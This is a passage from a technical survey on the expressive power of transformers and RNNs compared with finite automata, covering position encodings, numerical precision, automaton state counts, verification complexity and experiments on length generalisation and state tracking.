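The theorem also relies on strict masking, which means that a position cannot attend to itself. In most real transformers, each position also attends to itself, which makes those without position encodings slightly weaker. If a string begins with *bb*, its first two positions average identical vectors and so get identical results in every layer. Li and Cotterell use this to show that such a network cannot recognise the strings that begin with two *b*s.

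### Rotary encodings and local attention

Most current language models encode position by rotation. Before computing an attention score, the model rotates pairs of numbers in the query and the key by angles proportional to their respective positions, so that the score depends on the distance between the two positions. The angle grows with position at a different rate for each pair.

*Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete et al., 2026) shows that what RoPE adds depends on whether the rotations repeat. If every pair returns to its starting angle after a whole number of positions, the network gains tests such as "this position is even". At fixed precision with soft attention, it then recognises exactly the languages that P and these tests can define. They include the strings of even length and the strings *ab*, *abab*, *ababab* and so on. The network still cannot recognise the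 language of strings that contain *ab* without a gap, or PARITY, which requires counting 1s rather than positions. All the languages it can recognise are regular, although some, such as the strings of even length, are not star-free.

The usual rotations never repeat, because the fastest pair rotates by one radian per position and no whole number of radians makes a whole number of turns. Jerad and colleagues have no exact description of what these networks recognise over all lengths, but they prove that such a network can look back a fixed number of positions, up to a maximum length that depends on the precision.

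A head that uses only the fastest pair illustrates where that maximum comes from. It scores each position by the cosine of its distance from the target, treated as an angle in radians, so the target gets the top score of 1. But 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns, so the position 44 places before the target scores 0.9998. Because 710 radians is even closer to 113 full turns, the position 710 places before the target has a score so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to 1.

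Fixed precision alone therefore does not guarantee an automaton once a transformer has position encodings. In principle, an encoding could use one bit at each position to mark whether the number of symbols before it is prime. A network could then recognise the strings of prime length, which no finite automaton can do. The position number takes about log₂ *n* bits, and an exact rotation angle depends on all of them. If the software stores the position in a fixed number of bits, the counter must eventually repeat or stop changing, and so must the encoding. An exact automaton then exists, although a 32-bit counter can number more than four billion positions before it repeats or stops.

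Many models also restrict some heads to a fixed number of recent positions to save computation. In *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers*, Li and Cotterell (2026) prove that this can make a network more powerful, again assuming fixed precision and no position encodings. A head restricted to the immediately preceding position adds an operator for "at the previous position". A network with only such heads can recognise exactly the languages in which membership depends on a fixed number of final symbols. A network that combines them with ordinary heads can recognise strings that end in *b*, strings that contain *a* immediately followed by *b*, and brackets that never nest, such as *ababab* with *a* as the opening bracket.

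A window of one position is the most powerful choice, because a head with a window of two can detect a symbol but not which of the two positions it came from. However, replacing a single head that has a window of *k* can take up to *k* layers of one-position heads.

The combined network still cannot recognise brackets that nest two deep. Their automaton has to distinguish depth 0 from depth 1, and the string *ab* returns it to whichever depth it started from. After a long enough run of *ab*s, a head that attends only to recent symbols cannot determine the depth, and the "past" operator does not help.

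### Precision that grows with the input

At log precision, the number of bits used to store each value is proportional to log *n*, which is enough for a position or a count, so these networks can decide MAJORITY. If a string of *n* symbols has one more 1 than 0s, the share of 1s exceeds one half by 1/(2*n*), and it takes about log₂ *n* bits to distinguish that share from one half. If the simple averaging network that decides MAJORITY in exact arithmetic stores the share in the standard 16-bit format, a majority of one rounds to exactly one half in strings of more than 2,048 symbols. A better design can handle longer strings, but no design with fixed precision can decide MAJORITY at every length.

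Transformers can also recognise balanced brackets by counting, although this language is not regular either. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and no prefix has more closing than opening ones. Lin and Barcelo describe a logic that can count earlier positions and compare the counts. Soft-attention transformers with enough precision can evaluate all its formulas.

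In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal found an upper limit on the languages that log-precision transformers can recognise. They translated every such transformer into a sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers. Ordinary first-order logic can state that some position, or every position, has a property. A majority quantifier can state that more than half of the positions do, so one short sentence can define MAJORITY. The languages these sentences define are all in TC⁰, the circuit class that extends AC⁰ with majority gates.

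This is only an upper limit. PARITY lies within it, so the result neither proves nor rules out that a given type of log-precision transformer can recognise PARITY. The limit may still exclude some regular languages. Lin and Barcelo noted in 2025 that nobody knew whether TC⁰ contains them all. The standard candidate for an exception is tracking the order of five cups as they are swapped, which an automaton can do with 120 states, one for each order. If TC⁰ excludes that language, log-precision transformers cannot recognise it, even though they can count without limit.

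| Network | Precision | Position encoding | Languages it can recognise | Exact automaton for unlimited input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | fixed | none needed | only regular ones | always |
| RNN with extra steps | unbounded | none needed | any that a computer program can | not always |
| Transformer, unique hard attention, masked | fixed or unbounded | none | exactly the star-free ones | always |
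| Transformer, unique hard attention | unbounded | any | some in AC⁰, including palindromes but not PARITY or MAJORITY | not always |
| Transformer, soft attention, strictly masked | fixed | none | those definable with "past" | always |
| The same, with added one-position heads | fixed | none | those definable with "past" and "previous" | always |
| Transformer, soft attention, strictly masked | fixed | repeating rotations | those definable with "past" and tests such as "even position" | always |
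| Transformer, soft attention, strictly masked | fixed | usual rotations, exact angles | no exact description known | not proved |
| Transformer, soft attention | logarithmic | various | within TC⁰, including MAJORITY | not always |

At fixed precision, each of these idealised models therefore has an exact automaton, even for inputs of unlimited length, provided that any position encoding it uses eventually repeats. At log precision, some of the models have no exact automaton, because they can recognise MAJORITY on strings of every length, which requires distinguishing infinitely many cases.

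### Which assumption fits real hardware?

Fixed precision is literally correct, because a chip does not add bits to its numbers when a user pastes in a longer document. Lin and Barcelo accept this but point out that engineers can install hardware with more precision and memory, which is why theorists also study precision that grows with the input. Their overview assumes unlimited precision for simplicity. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe precision proportional to log *n* as a common assumption.

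Whether log precision describes a deployed model well depends on the model's number format and the length of its window. Counting to one million takes 20 bits. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant bits, so it can represent every count and position in a window of a million tokens. Log precision is therefore a good description of a model that uses this format, within that window. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, has only eight significant bits and represents every whole number only up to 256. Chips often add up long sums in 32 bits even when they store the results in 16, so log precision can describe some parts of a model well and others poorly.

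Li and Cotterell's proof relies on attention weights rounding to zero when a head spreads them over too many positions. By their formula, a head can cover about 17 million positions in the standard 16-bit format before this happens, and more than 10⁴⁴ in the 32-bit one. The transformers in their experiments used 32-bit numbers and strings of at most 500 symbols, yet they reached perfect accuracy on exactly the languages that the theorem allows. They failed on the others, as the theorem predicts, but rounding cannot be the reason at these lengths. The failures probably come from limits on what training can find.

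By Savitch's argument, assuming log precision also gives the better idea of what an explanation should contain. The exact automaton for the counting LSTM needs a separate state for every value up to 16,777,216, but a programmer would describe the same network as a counter with a maximum.

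## How many states would an exact automaton need?

The table's count of about *T^K* states, one for each text that fits in the window, is only an upper limit. The number of states an exact automaton needs depends on the task. MAJORITY needs at most one more state than the number of tokens in the window, while copying needs far more.

### Copying

Each of Savitch's strings is a word followed by a marker and the same word again. An exact automaton needs a different state at the marker for each possible first word, because if two words led to the same state, it would also accept a string that starts with one and ends with the other. A vocabulary of *T* tokens gives *T^n* words of *n* tokens, so the automaton needs at least *T^n* states. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and words of twenty tokens, that is about 10⁹⁴ states.

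Allowing an automaton some mistakes hardly reduces the number of states it needs. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, consider a machine that reads a random string and then has to copy it. What it writes depends only on its state after reading the string, so a machine with *S* states can write at most *S* different copies. With 10⁹⁰ states, it could correctly copy at most about one in 9,500 strings of twenty tokens.

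Storing twenty tokens takes just 313 bits, which fit into ten 32-bit numbers. The state diagram is enormous only because it has a separate state for every possible twenty-token sequence.

### How attention copies

A transformer can copy a string without summarising it in a single state. Suppose the original is *b d a d c* and the transformer has written *b d a* so far. In the original, *d* follows the last two letters written, *d a*, so the transformer writes *d*. The last two letters are now *a d*, and *c* follows them in the original, so it writes *c*.

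Two layers of attention are enough. In the lower layer, heads that attend only to recent positions label each position with the letters just before it. In the upper layer, a head uses the latest letters as its query, finds the position whose label matches them, and copies the letter at that position. Interpretability researchers call this kind of head an induction head. Matching a single letter would fail in the example because *d* occurs twice and is followed by a different letter each time.

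Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer of this kind, which matches sequences of *m* tokens, makes a mistake only if some such sequence occurs twice in the original. For random strings of length *L* and a vocabulary of *T* tokens, the probability of such a repetition is below *L*²/*T^m*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a transformer that matches pairs therefore fails on fewer than one in 2,500 random strings of 1,000 tokens. The same network also copies shorter strings, and the width it needs grows only with the logarithm of the length. A finite-state machine with the same success rate would need about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ states.

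The transformer still stores the string, in a working memory that grows in proportion to the string's length. Jelassi and colleagues show that copying requires nearly that much memory. The transformer's fixed parameters contain only the rule for looking things up. An automaton has no separate working memory, so its states have to represent all the possible contents of the transformer's memory.

### State counts as the window grows

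*Automaticity* (Shallit and Breitbart, 1994) studies how closely finite automata can approximate nonregular languages. The automaticity of a language at length *n* is the number of states in the smallest deterministic finite automaton that agrees with it on all strings of up to *n* symbols, regardless of what the automaton does on longer strings. This number is the size of the smallest exact automaton for a recogniser with a window of *n* tokens.

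The Myhill–Nerode method still works, with one change. Glaister and Shallit explain in *Automaticity III* that two prefixes now need separate states only if some continuation distinguishes them and both resulting strings have at most *n* symbols. The automaticity is the size of the largest set of prefixes in which every pair needs separate states.

For MAJORITY and *n* = 10, such a set contains the empty string, the runs of one to five 1s and the runs of one to five 0s. Adding four 0s separates 1111 from 11111, and adding five 1s separates 0000 from 00000. Similar suffixes separate the other pairs, so an exact automaton needs at least eleven states. The counter that runs from −5 to +5 has eleven, so no smaller DFA can replace it on strings of up to ten symbols.

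Other languages need far more states. *Lower bounds for the state complexity of probabilistic languages* (Fijalkow, 2019) describes a machine for strings with equal numbers of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s. It uses one counter for the difference between the *a*s and *b*s and another for the difference between the *a*s and *c*s, so its number of states grows with the square of the length *n*. For strings that consist of a word of 0s and 1s written twice in a row, Glaister and Shallit give a lower bound of about 2^(*n*/2) states.

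| Language | Up to 10 symbols | Up to 100 symbols | Up to 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| MAJORITY | 11 | 101 | 1,001 |
| Equal numbers of *a*, *b* and *c* | at most 441 | at most 40,401 | at most 4,004,001 |
| A binary word followed by itself | at least 32 | at least 10¹⁵ | at least 10¹⁵⁰ |

Richard Karp proved in 1967 that the automaticity of every non-regular language is at least (*n* + 3)/2 for infinitely many lengths *n*, as *Automata theory on sliding windows* (2017) states the result. Automaticity therefore either stays below a fixed limit or repeatedly reaches at least about half the length. If a network would recognise a non-regular language without its window, an exact automaton for a window of a million tokens could easily need half a million states. Karp's theorem does not guarantee this for any particular window, because the bound may fail at some lengths.

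A window can also hide differences between prefixes. Glaister and Shallit use a language in which a binary word of *k* symbols is followed by the same word, a 1 and then 2^*k* zeros. In strings of up to 1,000 symbols, the copied word can have at most nine symbols, because a tenth would require 1,024 zeros. Fewer than 370,000 states are enough for these strings. But a machine that also handled longer strings correctly would need a different state for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ binary words of 1,000 symbols, which is more than 10³⁰¹ states. An explanation that is complete for one window can therefore leave out most of what the network would do with a longer one.

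These counts are for deterministic automata, which are in one state at a time. A nondeterministic automaton can have several possible runs on the same string and accepts if at least one succeeds. Fijalkow shows that this makes it easy to check that two words differ, because each run needs to store only one position and its symbol, and a single mismatch is enough. Nondeterminism doesn't make it easier to check that two words are equal, for which Glaister and Shallit prove the same exponential bound. Alternating automata can also require every run to succeed, and the number of states they need to check equality grows only linearly with the length. They are closer to a transformer, which also makes many comparisons in parallel. But their behaviour depends on several states at once, so a reader can't follow a single path through a diagram.

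### Counters inside the input

For copying, the automaton's size grows exponentially with the length of the string. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, ask how large the automaton can be relative to the transformer, measuring both by the number of bits needed to write them down. Their transformers use unique hard attention and masking, without position encodings, so each one recognises a star-free language and has an exact automaton for strings of any length.

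Their construction starts with a string that counts in binary. With four bits, it consists of sixteen blocks:

0000*a*# 0001*b*# 0010*a*# … 1111*b*#

The network has to check that each number is one more than the number before it. Lower layers pass the bits along one position at a time until each # has the four bits of its own block. A head at each # then attends to the previous # and compares the two numbers. Adding one in binary changes one bit from 0 to 1 and every bit to its right from 1 to 0, and the bits to its left stay the same. For example, 0101 becomes 0110. If the numbers must start at 0000 and end at 1111, the network accepts only strings with all sixteen blocks. With *N* bits, it accepts only strings with 2^*N* blocks, although the network grows only polynomially with *N*.

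The next step is to arrange the blocks in a grid. The block numbers run from 0 to 2^*N* − 1 and then restart at 0. Each run forms a row, and the block number gives the column. A head can find the cell directly above the current one by attending to the most recent earlier block with the same number. Its attention score is the number of matching bits, which is highest when all *N* match. Earlier blocks in the same column tie for the highest score, and a rule that breaks ties in favour of the latest position selects the one in the previous row.

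The letters in each row can now spell out a much larger binary number, with one digit per column. With *N* = 2 there are four columns, and the rows run

0000, 1000, 0100, 1100, 0010, …, 1111,

with the lowest digit on the left. To add one, change 1s to 0s from the left until the first 0, change that to a 1, and leave the rest. Whether a digit is correct depends only on the cell above it and on whether the change has reached it from the left, which the neighbouring cell can record. The network checks every cell this way, and a last head at the end of the string looks for any cell that failed.

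A row with 2^*N* digits can take 2^(2^*N*) values, so the counter has that many rows. For *N* = 2 that is 16 rows, for *N* = 3 it is 256, and for *N* = 10 it is about 10³⁰⁸. The counter's values are written in the input, not stored in the network, which only checks each cell against two others. In the actual proof, the rows record the steps of a Turing machine that counts like this, so the same method can encode any computation that fits into 2^*N* cells of memory.

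An automaton for this language must have more states than the shortest accepted string has symbols. Otherwise it would visit some state twice while reading that string, and cutting out the symbols between the two visits would leave a shorter string that it also accepts. The shortest string in the language has more than 2^(2^*N*) symbols, so the automaton must have more than 2^(2^*N*) states.

Bergsträßer and colleagues also prove that the number of states is at most doubly exponential in the length of the transformer's description. Every number that arises in one of these transformers takes only polynomially many bits, so there are at most exponentially many different vectors. For each layer and each possible vector, there is a formula that is true at exactly the positions where that vector occurs. The formulas are in linear temporal logic (LTL), which extends the logic of "past" with operators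 such as "since" and "until". Together they are at most exponentially longer than the transformer's description, and the standard conversion from LTL to an automaton adds at most one more exponential.

An RNN or an LTL formula can be more compact than a list of states, but either would still be exponentially large here. An RNN with *b* bits of memory has 2^*b* possible states, so it needs at least 2^*N* bits to have 2^(2^*N*) states. For *N* = 40, that is about 137 gigabytes. An LTL formula for the doubly exponential counter has to be exponentially long, because any LTL formula that accepts at least one string accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the length of the formula. Conversely, every LTL formula has an equivalent transformer that is at most polynomially larger.

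Bergsträßer and colleagues nevertheless describe what the network does in a short program, written in B-RASP, a small language whose operations mirror hard attention. The program has five parts, which check the format of the blocks, the column numbers, the final cell, the edges of the grid and the match between neighbouring cells. Someone who read the program would understand the network without seeing a state diagram.

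### Proving that an explanation is exact

The same construction makes even a very small explanation hard to verify. For example, an automaton with one state can express the claim that a network rejects every string. Checking that claim requires determining whether the network accepts any string, and Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that this problem is EXPSPACE-complete for their transformers. This means that it is among the hardest problems that a program can solve with memory exponential in the size of the input. Determining whether two such transformers accept the same strings is also EXPSPACE-complete.

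The problem is this hard because the input can encode a computation. A network can be built to accept a string only if it correctly records a computation that ends in success. Checking whether the network accepts any string then means checking whether the computation succeeds. No program can do this for every network in polynomial time, although comparing two DFAs takes only polynomial time. Lin and Barcelo regard the result as a new challenge for verification. Particular networks may well be much easier to check than the worst case.

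Testing cannot replace a proof here, because the shortest string on which an explanation fails may have more than 2^(2^*N*) symbols. A string that long could never fit in a limited context window, but checking all the shorter ones can still be hard. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange show in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) that deciding whether a transformer accepts any input is NP-hard even when input length is limited, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

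Real transformers use soft attention, for which Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the succinctness question open. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) answers a related question about fixed-precision transformers that also round their numbers inside attention. If two such transformers differ, the shortest string that reveals the difference is at most exponentially long in the size of the networks, and sometimes it is that long. For example, a one-layer transformer with *p* bits of precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 2^*p* *a*s. A one-state automaton that rejects every string is correct on all strings shorter than that, and for *p* = 32 its first error comes after more than four billion *a*s. An exact automaton for this language needs 2^*p* + 1 states, so soft attention can also be exponentially more compact than an automaton.

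Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, calculate a length *C* such that any two of these transformers that agree on all strings of up to *C* symbols must agree on every string. Their proof uses an automaton that tracks both networks at once. Its states reflect what the networks have stored about earlier positions, and since nothing stored ever disappears, the automaton never returns to a state it has left. Each string can therefore move it to a new state only a limited number of times. If the automaton can reach a state in which the networks disagree, some string of at most *C* symbols takes it there.

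In principle this turns a finite test into a proof, but nobody could carry out the test. One of the two formulas for *C* grows exponentially with the width of a head. For heads with 64 numbers in a 16-bit format, it gives more than 10³¹² symbols. The other depends on the alphabet and the number of layers, and Henry and colleagues acknowledge that its constants are too large to give realistic figures.

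If a transformer does not round inside attention, even this kind of test is impossible. Yang and colleagues prove that no program can determine in every case whether two such transformers are equivalent, even with only two layers. So no formula can give a safe length *C*, because a program could then decide equivalence by comparing the networks on all strings up to that length.

### Do trained networks need so many states?

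These theorems show that certain networks exist, but training may never produce them. Bergsträßer and colleagues say that it is still an open question whether transformers can learn such compact solutions, and that the experimental evidence is mixed. Nobody has reported a network that learned a doubly exponential counter from ordinary text.

Experiments on longer inputs also suggest that trained networks are often simpler than the worst case. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) points out that transformers often generalise to longer strings rather quickly, even though the theoretical bounds are exponential or impossible to compute. Yang and colleagues reply that this success is always partial. Networks in published experiments have generalised from strings of 50 symbols to 150, or from 40 to 500, but their performance declines once the strings are long enough.

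The objection fails for copying. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 50 letters. One version, in which some attention heads attend only to recent positions, then copied strings of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly. There are 26¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴¹⁵, strings of 1,000 letters. A finite-state machine that matched the network's output would also copy nearly all of them, so it would need nearly that many states.

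The lower bound on the number of states holds even though the trained network doesn't copy perfectly, because the bound depends only on how many strings the network gets right. To find out how the network worked, Jelassi and colleagues replaced part of each string with a sequence that already occurred elsewhere in it. Repeated sequences of up to four letters made little difference, but accuracy dropped when they had five or more, which suggests that the network finds its place by matching about five letters. An exact explanation would also have to reproduce those mistakes.

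Networks trained on ordinary text can copy too. Jelassi and colleagues gave language models a made-up phone book and asked for one person's number. Once the book had at least 70 entries, the smallest Pythia transformer, with 410 million parameters, did better than the largest Mamba model, which has 2.8 billion parameters and a memory of fixed size. An automaton that could always give the right number for any of 70 people would need a separate state for every possible list of 70 numbers, which comes to 10⁷⁰⁰ states if each number has ten digits.

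Mamba's failure does not prove that it had too few states. Seventy phone numbers take up about 2,300 bits, and Jelassi and colleagues note that the larger Mamba models had enough memory to hold the texts they failed to copy. The models had trouble learning to use that memory. Phone numbers are also less predictable than most text, so this test does not establish how much memory ordinary text requires.

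Henry and colleagues trained transformers on two other tasks for which an exact automaton is very large. In one, the network must output whether every letter of an alphabet has appeared yet. An automaton must track which letters have appeared, so a twenty-letter alphabet requires 2²⁰ states, or 1,048,576. In the other, the network must output all the letters that have so far followed the current one. Eight letters form 64 possible pairs, and a Moore machine needs more than 10¹⁷ states to track which have occurred. Given enough examples of sufficient length, the networks learned both tasks, and they also did well on strings five times as long. Unlike the bound for copying, these counts assume an exact match. On long random strings, nearly every letter and pair has appeared, so a much smaller machine would usually be right.

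Twenty two-state machines, one per letter, can run side by side and record the same information as the million-state automaton for twenty letters, with only forty states in total. The task with pairs needs 64 such machines and one more that stores the current letter. An explanation made of several small machines can therefore be exact and readable even when the equivalent single automaton is far too large to draw.

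## Do trained networks learn the automaton behind their data?

To test whether a network has learned an automaton, researchers can choose the automaton, generate strings from it, train the network on short strings and test it on longer ones. PARITY needs two states however long the string is, so a network that worked like the two-state machine would do as well on 500 symbols as on 40.

### Tests on longer strings

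In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) trained small transformers on 27 formal languages, mostly with 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. After each symbol, the network had to give all the symbols that could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every answer was right. On PARITY, the transformers got 69% of strings right at the training lengths and none at lengths of 51 to 100. LSTMs got all the strings right.

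Even on the strings *aa*, *aaaa*, *aaaaaa* and so on, which only require telling even positions from odd ones, the network scored 100% at the training lengths and 0% beyond them. When it could learn its own position encodings, it learned ones that alternated between two values, but it had none for positions it had never seen. With a fixed encoding that alternates forever, it also got the longer strings right. The same encoding did not help with strings whose length is a multiple of four.

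The transformers did much better on some languages that have no finite automaton. In one of these, strings contain two kinds of brackets, and each kind must balance on its own, although the two may overlap. Transformers without position encodings got 100% of strings right at lengths of 51 to 100 and 93% at 101 to 150. Their attention weights were nearly uniform, and the output of attention had a 0.99 correlation with the current bracket depth divided by the length of the string so far. These networks averaged over the whole string, like the one that decides MAJORITY.

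Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 20,910 models and 15 tasks. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them, with regular languages at the bottom and languages that need a stack or a tape above them. The models were trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. Each score is the share of output symbols that the best of ten runs got right.

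Simple RNNs scored 100% on all four regular tasks. Transformers scored 52% on PARITY, where guessing gives 50%, and 24% on arithmetic modulo 5, where guessing gives 20%. The only regular task they did well on, at 96%, requires comparing just the first and last symbols. But on sorting, which is near the top of the hierarchy, transformers scored 92% and RNNs 28%. Delétang and colleagues tried five ways of encoding positions and suspect that encodings not seen in training cause many of the transformers' failures. First-layer activations looked similar for strings of 40 and 50 symbols but very different for strings of 150.

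One of the RNNs that solved PARITY had four clusters of internal states, one for each combination of the parity and the last symbol. So even perfect answers on long strings do not show that a network contains the smallest automaton.

### A shortcut for PARITY

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied how a transformer can track an automaton without passing a state from symbol to symbol. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to output an automaton's state after every symbol of a random 100-symbol string. The networks could not memorise the answers, because they were trained on at most a million strings. For each of 19 automata, including one that tracks five swapped cups, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new strings of the same kind.

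A network with 16 layers cannot carry out 100 updates at one per layer. It has to use what Liu and colleagues call a shortcut, a method in which the number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string. They prove that every automaton has one. Each symbol gives a rule that sends every state to some next state. A network can combine the rules for neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 symbols.

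PARITY has a shortcut with a single layer:

1. An attention head gives equal weight to all positions so far, which yields the share of 1s. After 1011 the share is 3/4.
2. Together with the position, the share gives the number of 1s, here 3.
3. The feed-forward layer converts the number into "even" or "odd".

The last step is the weak one. The correct output alternates between 0 and 1 as the number of 1s increases, so the feed-forward layer has to learn a zigzag. An ordinary layer can make only a limited number of bends, and its output continues in a straight line after the last one, so training has to place each bend separately. But if 0 and 1 are equally likely, only about one in two billion random 100-symbol strings has eighty or more 1s, so the layer gets almost no training on such counts.

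The trained networks failed in the way this account predicts. When Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of 1s in the test strings, accuracy dropped, most of all on strings whose number of 1s had been rare in training. Accuracy also fell sharply on longer strings. Shifting the positions at random during training reduced the errors but did not eliminate them, so unfamiliar positions were not the only cause. LSTMs made no errors in either test, and neither did transformers that output each intermediate state and gave more weight to recent positions.

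A counter that stops at both ends, like the one from −5 to +5, has a different shortcut. A network can find the last time the counter pushed against either end, then count up and down from there. Liu and colleagues found attention heads that picked out exactly those moments in a transformer trained on a similar task. But they could interpret only a few of their simplest networks, and they do not claim that the others use the methods in their proofs.

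### Counting programs

If transformers tend to learn by counting, they should generalise on tasks that a short counting program can solve. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) made this idea precise with C-RASP, a counting language in the RASP family. Each line of a C-RASP program computes either a yes/no answer or a whole number at every position. It can test which symbol is there, combine earlier answers, count the positions so far where an earlier answer was yes, and add, subtract or compare counts. An extended version can also test properties such as whether a position is even, and look back a fixed distance.

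Balanced brackets take three lines:

1. *Depth* is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones.
2. *Error* is yes wherever the depth is below zero.
3. Accept if, at the last position, the depth is zero and the number of errors so far is zero.

On the string `())(`, the depths are 1, 0, −1 and 0. The program rejects the string because the depth is negative at the third position. The same three lines work on strings of any length, which no finite automaton can do.

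Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner generalises whenever such a program exists. The learner is given the right answers for all strings up to half the length of its window. It then picks one of the simplest transformers that reproduce those answers, as measured by a score that counts layers, heads, precision, the size of the weights and attention to distant positions. Only finitely many algorithms are possible under a given limit on the score, and every wrong one fails at some length, so only correct ones are left once the window is long enough. Real training doesn't include every such string or minimise this score. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the window must be, and Yang and colleagues proved in their work on length bounds that no program can compute a sufficient length in general.

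The experiments nevertheless fitted the theory. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages from the 2020 study. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which the team found C-RASP programs, but failed on the other four, which the team proved have no such program.

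One of the four describes a one-bit memory, often called a flip-flop. The symbol *a* stores one value, *b* stores the other, and *e* leaves the memory unchanged. A string belongs to the language if the last stored value was *b*. Two states are enough to recognize the language, but the counts of *a*s and *b*s do not determine which came last. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) uses this result to explain the occasional errors that transformers keep making on the task.

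*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) describes a practical version of the same problem. Suppose a plan adds colours to a bag and removes them again. If additions and removals of each colour must alternate, subtracting the number of times red was removed from the number of times it was added shows whether red is in the bag. If the plan may add red when it is already there, the answer depends on the last action that added or removed red, as with the flip-flop.

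The size of an automaton is a poor guide to which languages transformers learn. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, give a procedure that determines whether C-RASP without tests of position can express any given regular language. In their main example, one language consists of strings made from the blocks *ab* and *bbaa*, and the other of strings made from *ab* and *aabb*. The smallest automaton for the first language has six states, counting the state for rejected strings, and the smallest for the second has five. Transformers generalise on the first language but fail on the second.

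The reason is clear from a running total of *a*s minus *b*s. The block *bbaa* takes the total from 0 to −1, −2, −1 and back to 0. Every trip below zero must contain each of these four steps exactly once, so a program can catch any mistake by comparing how often each step has occurred. The block *aabb* takes the total from 0 to 1, 2, 1 and back to 0, but *ab* takes it only to 1 and back, so the rise to 2 is optional. As a result, the valid string *aabbaabb* and the invalid string *abaababb* contain each kind of step the same number of times.

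Li and Cotterell tested a narrower prediction, that transformers learn only the languages definable with the single operator "past". They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols, with 15 runs per language. The best transformer run was perfect on all five languages inside the class, although the average was as low as 89% on one. For languages outside the class, the best transformer run reached only 52% on PARITY, 65% on recognising strings by their last symbol and 88% on brackets that never nest. The best LSTM run was perfect on every language.

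The two predictions conflict over strings of brackets that never nest, a language that C-RASP can express and "past" cannot. Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers, which had to list the legal next symbols, got all of these strings right at lengths of 51 to 100. Li and Cotterell's transformers instead gave one answer at the end of each string, and their strings had up to 500 symbols. Across the published experiments, C-RASP has predicted the results better, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* calls it the most predictive account its authors know of.

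Details of the training setup can also determine whether a transformer generalises. For brackets nested at most two deep, the transformers in the 2020 study got only 3% of the longer strings right, while Huang and colleagues' networks generalised. Huang and colleagues began each string with a start symbol. Without one, a head that averages over a run of opening brackets gets the same result after one bracket as after ten. They also placed the training strings at random points in the window, so training covered every position encoding.

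Li and Cotterell also trained language models on three of their automata and looked for each automaton's states in the networks. For two languages within the class, a simple classifier could identify the current state from the activations. For the third language, which is outside the class, the best model chose a legal next symbol 98.3% of the time. However, the activations for different states overlapped, and even a more flexible classifier could not separate them completely.

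### Tracking variables in larger models

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests larger models on much longer inputs. Its benchmark, StateBench, gives a model a list of updates to some variables and asks for their final values. The updates come in four levels of difficulty:

| Update | Example | Transformers trained on the task | Four commercial models |
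|---|---|---|---|
| Set a constant | *x* = 4, never changed | good at training lengths, worse beyond | strong |
| Replace a value | *x* = 4, later *x* = 2 | good at training lengths, worse beyond | strong |
| Change a value using itself | *x* = *x* + 5, modulo a fixed number | fail to generalise beyond training lengths | fall to chance on long inputs |
| Swap two variables | *x* and *y* trade values | not fully learned even at training lengths | fall to chance on long inputs |

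The transformers had 275 million parameters, trained on lists of 8 to 256 updates, and were tested on lists of up to 64,000. Those without position encodings began to fail just beyond 256 updates, and those with rotary encodings began to fail at roughly ten times that length. Models built from Gated DeltaNet layers, a recent recurrent design, generalised perfectly on everything except swaps.

The transformers failed even on constants at these lengths, although Li and Cotterell's theorem implies that transformers can do this task. Li and Cotterell's perfect scores come from much shorter inputs, so those scores do not show that their networks had learned an automaton that works at every length.

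The commercial models were Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna. On the two harder kinds of update, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, well within the million-token windows of some current models. The benchmark's comparison with real Python code suggests that the harder kinds matter in practice, because in many programs changing almost any intermediate value can alter the result.

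The open models, trained on general text, were also sensitive to formatting. Some small models were nearly perfect on constants in one layout but close to chance when the same updates appeared as changes to spreadsheet cells. An automaton that takes the updates as its input symbols would give the same answer in both cases.

### A map of Manhattan

Strings of ordinary length can also expose a difference between a network and an automaton. Vafa and colleagues used the Myhill–Nerode theorem to test transformers on such strings. They trained the networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, each consisting of an origin, a destination and a list of turns. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and some from random walks. The largest had 1.5 billion parameters.

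By the usual measures, the networks had learned the city's street layout. The next turn they predicted as most likely was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a classifier could identify the current intersection from their activations in more than 90% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs.

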